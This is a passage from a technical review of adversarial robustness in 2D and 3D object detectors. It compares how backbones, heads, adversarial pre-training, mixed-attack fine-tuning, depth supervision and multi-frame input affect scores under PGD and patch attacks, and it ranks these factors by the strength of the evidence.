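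Tracking weakens the link between detection errors and driving errors when misses are scattered, but a low success rate per frame does not guarantee safety. ControlLoc needed about three frames to mislead the tracker. In a 60-frame clip, that would be a success rate of about 5% if measured by the share of frames with wrong boxes.

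## Finding which design and training choices cause the differences

Comparing detector versions does not show why one withstands an attack better than another. In the patch tests by Liang and colleagues, YOLO26 did better than YOLO11. Between the two releases, Ultralytics changed the head, the way the model predicts boxes, the training losses and the optimizer, and accuracy on clean images also rose. Any of these changes could explain the better result, and one could even have weakened the detector while the others made up for it.

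### Changing one factor at a time

To separate the causes, an evaluator has to train pairs of detectors that differ in only one respect. Two backbones, two heads and two training sets give a grid of eight detectors. The table uses invented numbers to show what mAP under attack might look like for such a grid.

| Backbone and head | Trained on COCO | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, two-stage head | 10 | 16 |
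| ResNet-50, object queries | 11 | 17 |
| Swin-T, two-stage head | 14 | 20 |
| Swin-T, object queries | 21 | 27 |

Training on BDD100K adds 6 points in every row. Replacing the two-stage head with object queries adds 1 point with ResNet-50 and 7 with Swin-T, so the effect of the head depends on the backbone. Comparing only the weakest detector (10) with the strongest (27) would show a gap of 17 points, but not how much each choice contributes to it.

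A smaller test starts from one detector and changes each factor separately, which takes four detectors instead of eight. If the starting detector were the weakest one, changing the head would add 1 point, the backbone 4 and the training data 6. These gains total 11 points, which leaves out the 6 points that come from combining Swin-T with object queries.

Besides the usual controls for a fair comparison, all eight detectors need the same number of training passes. The test images should come from a third dataset, such as nuScenes, so that neither training set has an advantage. If repeated training runs differ by 2 points, a 1-point effect from the detection head can't be distinguished from that variation.

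### Heads, backbones and pre-training

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, came close to such a grid on COCO. They put three heads on the same ResNet-50 backbone: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR, a faster-training variant of DETR. They then varied how the backbone was pre-trained. In adversarial pre-training, it learns to classify perturbed photographs instead of ordinary ones.

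The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5, first on clean images and then under attack. The attack was PGD with ε = 4 and 20 steps, run on each detector after training to raise its classification loss. In the last three columns, the whole detector also went through adversarial training on COCO.

| Head | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, adversarially pre-trained backbone | The same, with a ConvNeXt-T backbone |
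|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

Adversarial pre-training added 7 to 9 points under attack and 4 to 11 points on clean images, compared with adversarial training alone. Changing the head changed scores under attack by at most 2.5 points in any column. Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the head. The results support this well for adversarially trained detectors. With ordinary training, all three detectors failed almost completely, so any difference between their heads would show only at a smaller attack budget.

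The comparison of the two backbones is harder to interpret because their pre-trained weights came from different research groups with different training recipes. ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network about the same size as ResNet-50, added 4.3 to 6.9 points under attack. In a test in the paper's appendix that used ConvNeXt-T weights from another recipe, the gain over ResNet-50 fell to 4.3 points for Faster R-CNN and FCOS and to 1.2 for DN-DETR. Part of the apparent effect of architecture therefore comes from pre-training.

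Even the benefit of adversarial pre-training depends on the optimizer and learning rate used afterwards. In a separate test on VOC with ε = 8, Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with the optimizers SGD and AdamW. With SGD, adversarial pre-training raised mAP under attack from 15.7 to 29.0. With AdamW, it raised mAP only from 18.3 to 21.2, but cutting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth brought it to 32.2. The higher rate had apparently overwritten what the backbone learned in pre-training. When they froze the backbone, the detector still reached 30.0, so most of the robustness was already there before the backbone was trained on detection data.

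A likely mechanism is that a perturbation grows as it passes from layer to layer, so stopping it early helps most. Li and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by adversarially training only the early or only the late half of its layers. Its accuracy under attack was 38.6% with the early half trained this way and 9.9% with the late half.

### Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models on VOC images perturbed by different attacks. For each architecture, they varied only the fine-tuning images. The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for the most informative cases. EBAD used ε = 50, which severely distorts the images, and CAA used ε = 30.

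| Detector and fine-tuning images | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, no fine-tuning | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| YOLOv3, OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| YOLOv3, EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| YOLOv3, 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, no fine-tuning | 79.3 | 3.4 | 24.9 | 3.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, OSFD | 74.5 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
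| Faster R-CNN, EBAD | 74.9 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD | 74.3 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 65.8 |

OSFD and EBAD cause different kinds of error, so a detector trained on only one of these attacks remains vulnerable to the other. Training on both raised the lowest score from 53.5 to 64.8 for YOLOv3 and from 51.5 to 62.1 for Faster R-CNN. However, a detector trained on a single attack usually did slightly better against that attack than one trained on both.

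Adding clean images to the training set reduced robustness far more than it improved accuracy on clean images. When only a quarter of the fine-tuning images carried CAA perturbations, YOLOv3 scored 2 points higher on clean images than when all of them did, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

The scores under attack are probably too high, because Winter and colleagues do not say that they recomputed the attacks on the retrained detectors. A perturbation fitted to the new weights should lower the score, but YOLOv3 trained on EBAD images scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images perturbed by EBAD at ε = 10, which suggests that the attacks were not recomputed. The best Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues trained on VOC fell from 69.7 to 32.2 when they attacked its final weights. The two papers used different attacks, so the gap between about 65 and 32 has more than one cause,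 but it would be worth testing the mixture under a full-access attack before anyone relies on it.

### Resistance or a poor fit

A detector can also score well because the attack does not work properly on it. AARD, a defence from 2022, uses a second network to detect whether an image has been attacked. Its designers reported an mAP of 41.5 under a PGD attack on the classification loss, with ε = 8 and steps of 8. With steps that large, a pixel value that starts at 120 can only be 112, 120 or 128. Li and colleagues ran the designers' code and weights with steps of 2 and got an mAP of 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of an undefended detector. The second network detected only large changes, so it missed attacks made of many small steps.

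The loss of the objectness score raises the same problem. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, point out that an attacker cannot tell from the name YOLO whether a model has this score. Suppose an older model multiplies an objectness of 0.9 by a class score of 0.9 and gives a car a confidence of 0.81. Lowering the objectness to 0.2 reduces that confidence to 0.18, which hides the car, and also reduces the confidence for every other class. In YOLOv8, which has no objectness score, the attacker has to lower the "car" score and also keep the "truck" score from rising above the threshold.

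Removing the objectness score might make hiding an object slightly harder, but the evidence suggests that the protection is small. In Choi and Tian's tests on YOLOv4, attacking objectness did barely more damage than attacking the whole loss, which every detector has. Cao and colleagues' patches worked better against YOLO11, which has no objectness score, than against YOLOv4, which has one. Neither result isolates the effect of the score, because the models also differ in many other ways.

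Detectors without NMS are safe from attacks that slow NMS, but their boxes are not necessarily more reliable. PhantomSponges lowered mAP slightly more for DETR, which does not use NMS, than for YOLOv3, which does. Winter and colleagues measured accuracy but not running time, so their benchmark cannot show how much time a detector saves by omitting NMS.

A head that returns one box per object could even be easier to trick into missing objects, because the attacker has no cluster of overlapping boxes to suppress. YOLO26 is convenient for testing this because it has both kinds of head on the same backbone in the same file. An evaluator can attack each head with its own loss and compare missed objects, false boxes and time per image.

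Besides watching the attack's own loss, an evaluator can use two checks to tell whether a detector resists an attack or the attack is poorly suited to the detector. Raising ε far enough should bring mAP close to zero, because a very large perturbation can erase any object. Perturbations computed on another detector should not lower mAP more than those computed on the detector itself. If an attack fails either check, the evaluator should fix it before attributing the robustness to the detector's design.

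### Stages and receptive field

In Li and Shafto's experiment, the one-stage RetinaNet was nearly as hard to attack with targeted methods as the two-stage Faster R-CNN, which has the same type of backbone. This suggests that the number of stages matters little. In the grid by Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN and the one-stage FCOS also scored almost the same under attack (25.5 and 25.2) when they used the same adversarially pre-trained backbone. With ordinary training and an attack on box positions only, Faster R-CNN was the weakest of three detectors, scoring 0.1 compared with 4.8 for FCOS and 6.4 for DN-DETR.

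The receptive field is the area of the image that can influence one feature. A wide field lets a detector use the road to recognise a distant car, but it also lets a sticker on a bench affect the detection of a stop sign. Winter and colleagues describe patches that fool YOLOv2 without touching the object, and a proposed training remedy that limits how much a detector relies on the object's surroundings. Li and Shafto's finding that attacks work better from nearby also fits this explanation. They did not vary the receptive field while keeping the rest of the detector fixed, so its effect remains a plausible guess.

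### Attention, size and depth in 3D detectors

Some of the cleanest comparisons of design choices come from detectors that estimate positions in metres from several cameras. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked such detectors on a small subset of nuScenes, with full access to the models. Their main measure, the nuScenes detection score, combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. The table shows this score, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after each design change. Scores under attack are averages over small perturbations and patches of several strengths.

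| Change | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet: ResNet-50 to Swin-T | 37.7 to 40.4 | 10.7 to 10.7 |
| BEVDet: ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 | 37.7 to 38.6 | 10.7 to 12.7 |
| BEVDepth: ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 | 40.6 to 41.7 | 14.9 to 15.3 |
| BEVDet to BEVDepth, ResNet-50 | 37.7 to 40.6 | 10.7 to 14.9 |
| BEVDet to BEVDepth, ResNet-101 | 38.6 to 41.7 | 12.7 to 15.3 |
| DETR3D: training that samples rare classes more often | 42.2 to 43.4 | 17.6 to 19.5 |

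Attention is at most part of what makes some modern backbones more robust. BEVDet had the same average score under attack with Swin-T, which uses attention, as with ResNet-50, which does not. Swin-T did better against patches meant to change the class but worse against small perturbations meant to shift the box. Attention did help in another controlled pair, tested by Zhang and colleagues, where Mask R-CNN kept more objects under the outline attack ASC with Swin-T than with ResNet-50 on all three datasets. But ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, also brought a clear gain in the grid by Li and colleagues.

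The evidence on model size is also mixed. Xie and colleagues write that larger backbones consistently improve robustness, but the gain was 2 points for BEVDet and only 0.4 for BEVDepth. Nguyen and colleagues found no steady trend across four sizes of RTMDet. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a moderate relation between size and robustness across its 61 detectors, and describes the type of backbone and the way a detector proposes objects as more important. Because it compares ready-made models, the larger ones may also have had better training.

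BEVDepth differs from BEVDet only in how it learns to estimate depth, using distances measured by LiDAR during training. This raised the score under attack by 4.2 points with ResNet-50 and 2.6 with ResNet-101, and the clean score by about 3 with both. Better depth estimates therefore seem to help, although with ResNet-101 the score rose no more under attack than on clean images.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that models without a depth estimate could be the most robust, because DETR3D did best among the single-frame models, but that ranking doesn't hold under a stronger attack. Under ten steps of Auto-PGD, DETR3D scored 13.7, below FCOS3D (15.6) and PGD-Det (17.0), two older designs that process one image at a time. The ordinary PGD attack used steps of 0.1 with a limit of 5, so ten steps could change a pixel value by at most 1. Many of the averaged results therefore come from weak attacks.

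Combining the cameras into a bird's-eye view helped against only one kind of attack. When the attacker used small perturbations to try to shift boxes, BEVDepth, which uses this view, scored 16.9 and PGD-Det scored 11.1, both with a ResNet-101 backbone. When the attacker tried to change classes, PGD-Det scored 17.0 and BEVDepth 14.4. BEVDepth also used smaller images and sampled rare classes more often in training, so the bird's-eye view is not the only difference between them.

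### Using several frames

Several 3D detectors combine the current frame with earlier ones. If an attacker can change only the current frame, the earlier frames still show the car where it was. Xie and colleagues tested this attack on BEVDet and BEVDepth, and also attacked every frame used by BEVFormer.

| Detector | What the attacker changes | Clean score, one frame to several | Attacked score, one frame to several |
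|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | Current frame only | 37.7 to 45.7 | 10.7 to 15.9 |
| BEVDepth | Current frame only | 40.6 to 48.4 | 14.9 to 21.4 |
| BEVFormer-Small | Every frame | 26.2 to 47.9 | 13.2 to 15.9 |
| BEVFormer-Base | Every frame | 41.3 to 51.8 | 15.9 to 14.5 |

Adding clean earlier frames raised the scores of BEVDet and BEVDepth under attack by about half. When every frame was attacked, the larger BEVFormer did slightly worse with several frames than with one, and Xie and colleagues warn that errors can build up over time. The smaller BEVFormer did better with several frames, but its single-frame version was so poor on clean images that almost any extra information would have helped. The attack also moved BEVFormer's internal features away from their clean values. This error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh.

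A patch on a real car stays there from frame to frame, so it would usually appear in the earlier frames too. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) argues that patches designed for a single image are not enough to test bird's-eye-view detectors, and proposes patches that keep a consistent 3D position across cameras and over time. Any claim that using several frames protects a detector needs to be tested with patches like these.

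### Ranking the factors

The table orders the factors by how well the evidence supports an effect on robustness, with the experiment that would improve it most.

| Factor | State of the evidence | Most useful next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, especially of the backbone before detection training | Strong: large gains for three heads under full-access attacks | Repeat it with YOLO26 and other current detectors |
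| Type of backbone | Fairly strong, but mixed up with pre-training | Pre-train both backbones with one recipe |
| Depth learned from LiDAR, for 3D detectors | Moderate: two matched pairs on few images | Repeat it on the full dataset with a stronger attack |
| Clean earlier frames, for 3D detectors | Moderate, but only if the attacker cannot change them | Use a patch that stays in the scene |
| Model size | Mixed: gains from nearly none to moderate | Train one design at several sizes, three times each |
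| Attention | Mixed: one matched pair shows a gain and another shows none | Match backbones for size, data and clean mAP |
| One or two stages | Weak: little difference once the backbone is the same | Test ordinary detectors at budgets of 1 and 2 |
| Removing objectness or NMS | Weak, except that flooding can no longer slow NMS | Train YOLOX with and without objectness; attack both YOLO26 heads |
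| Receptive field | A mechanism without a controlled test | Vary the field and keep the number of weights fixed |
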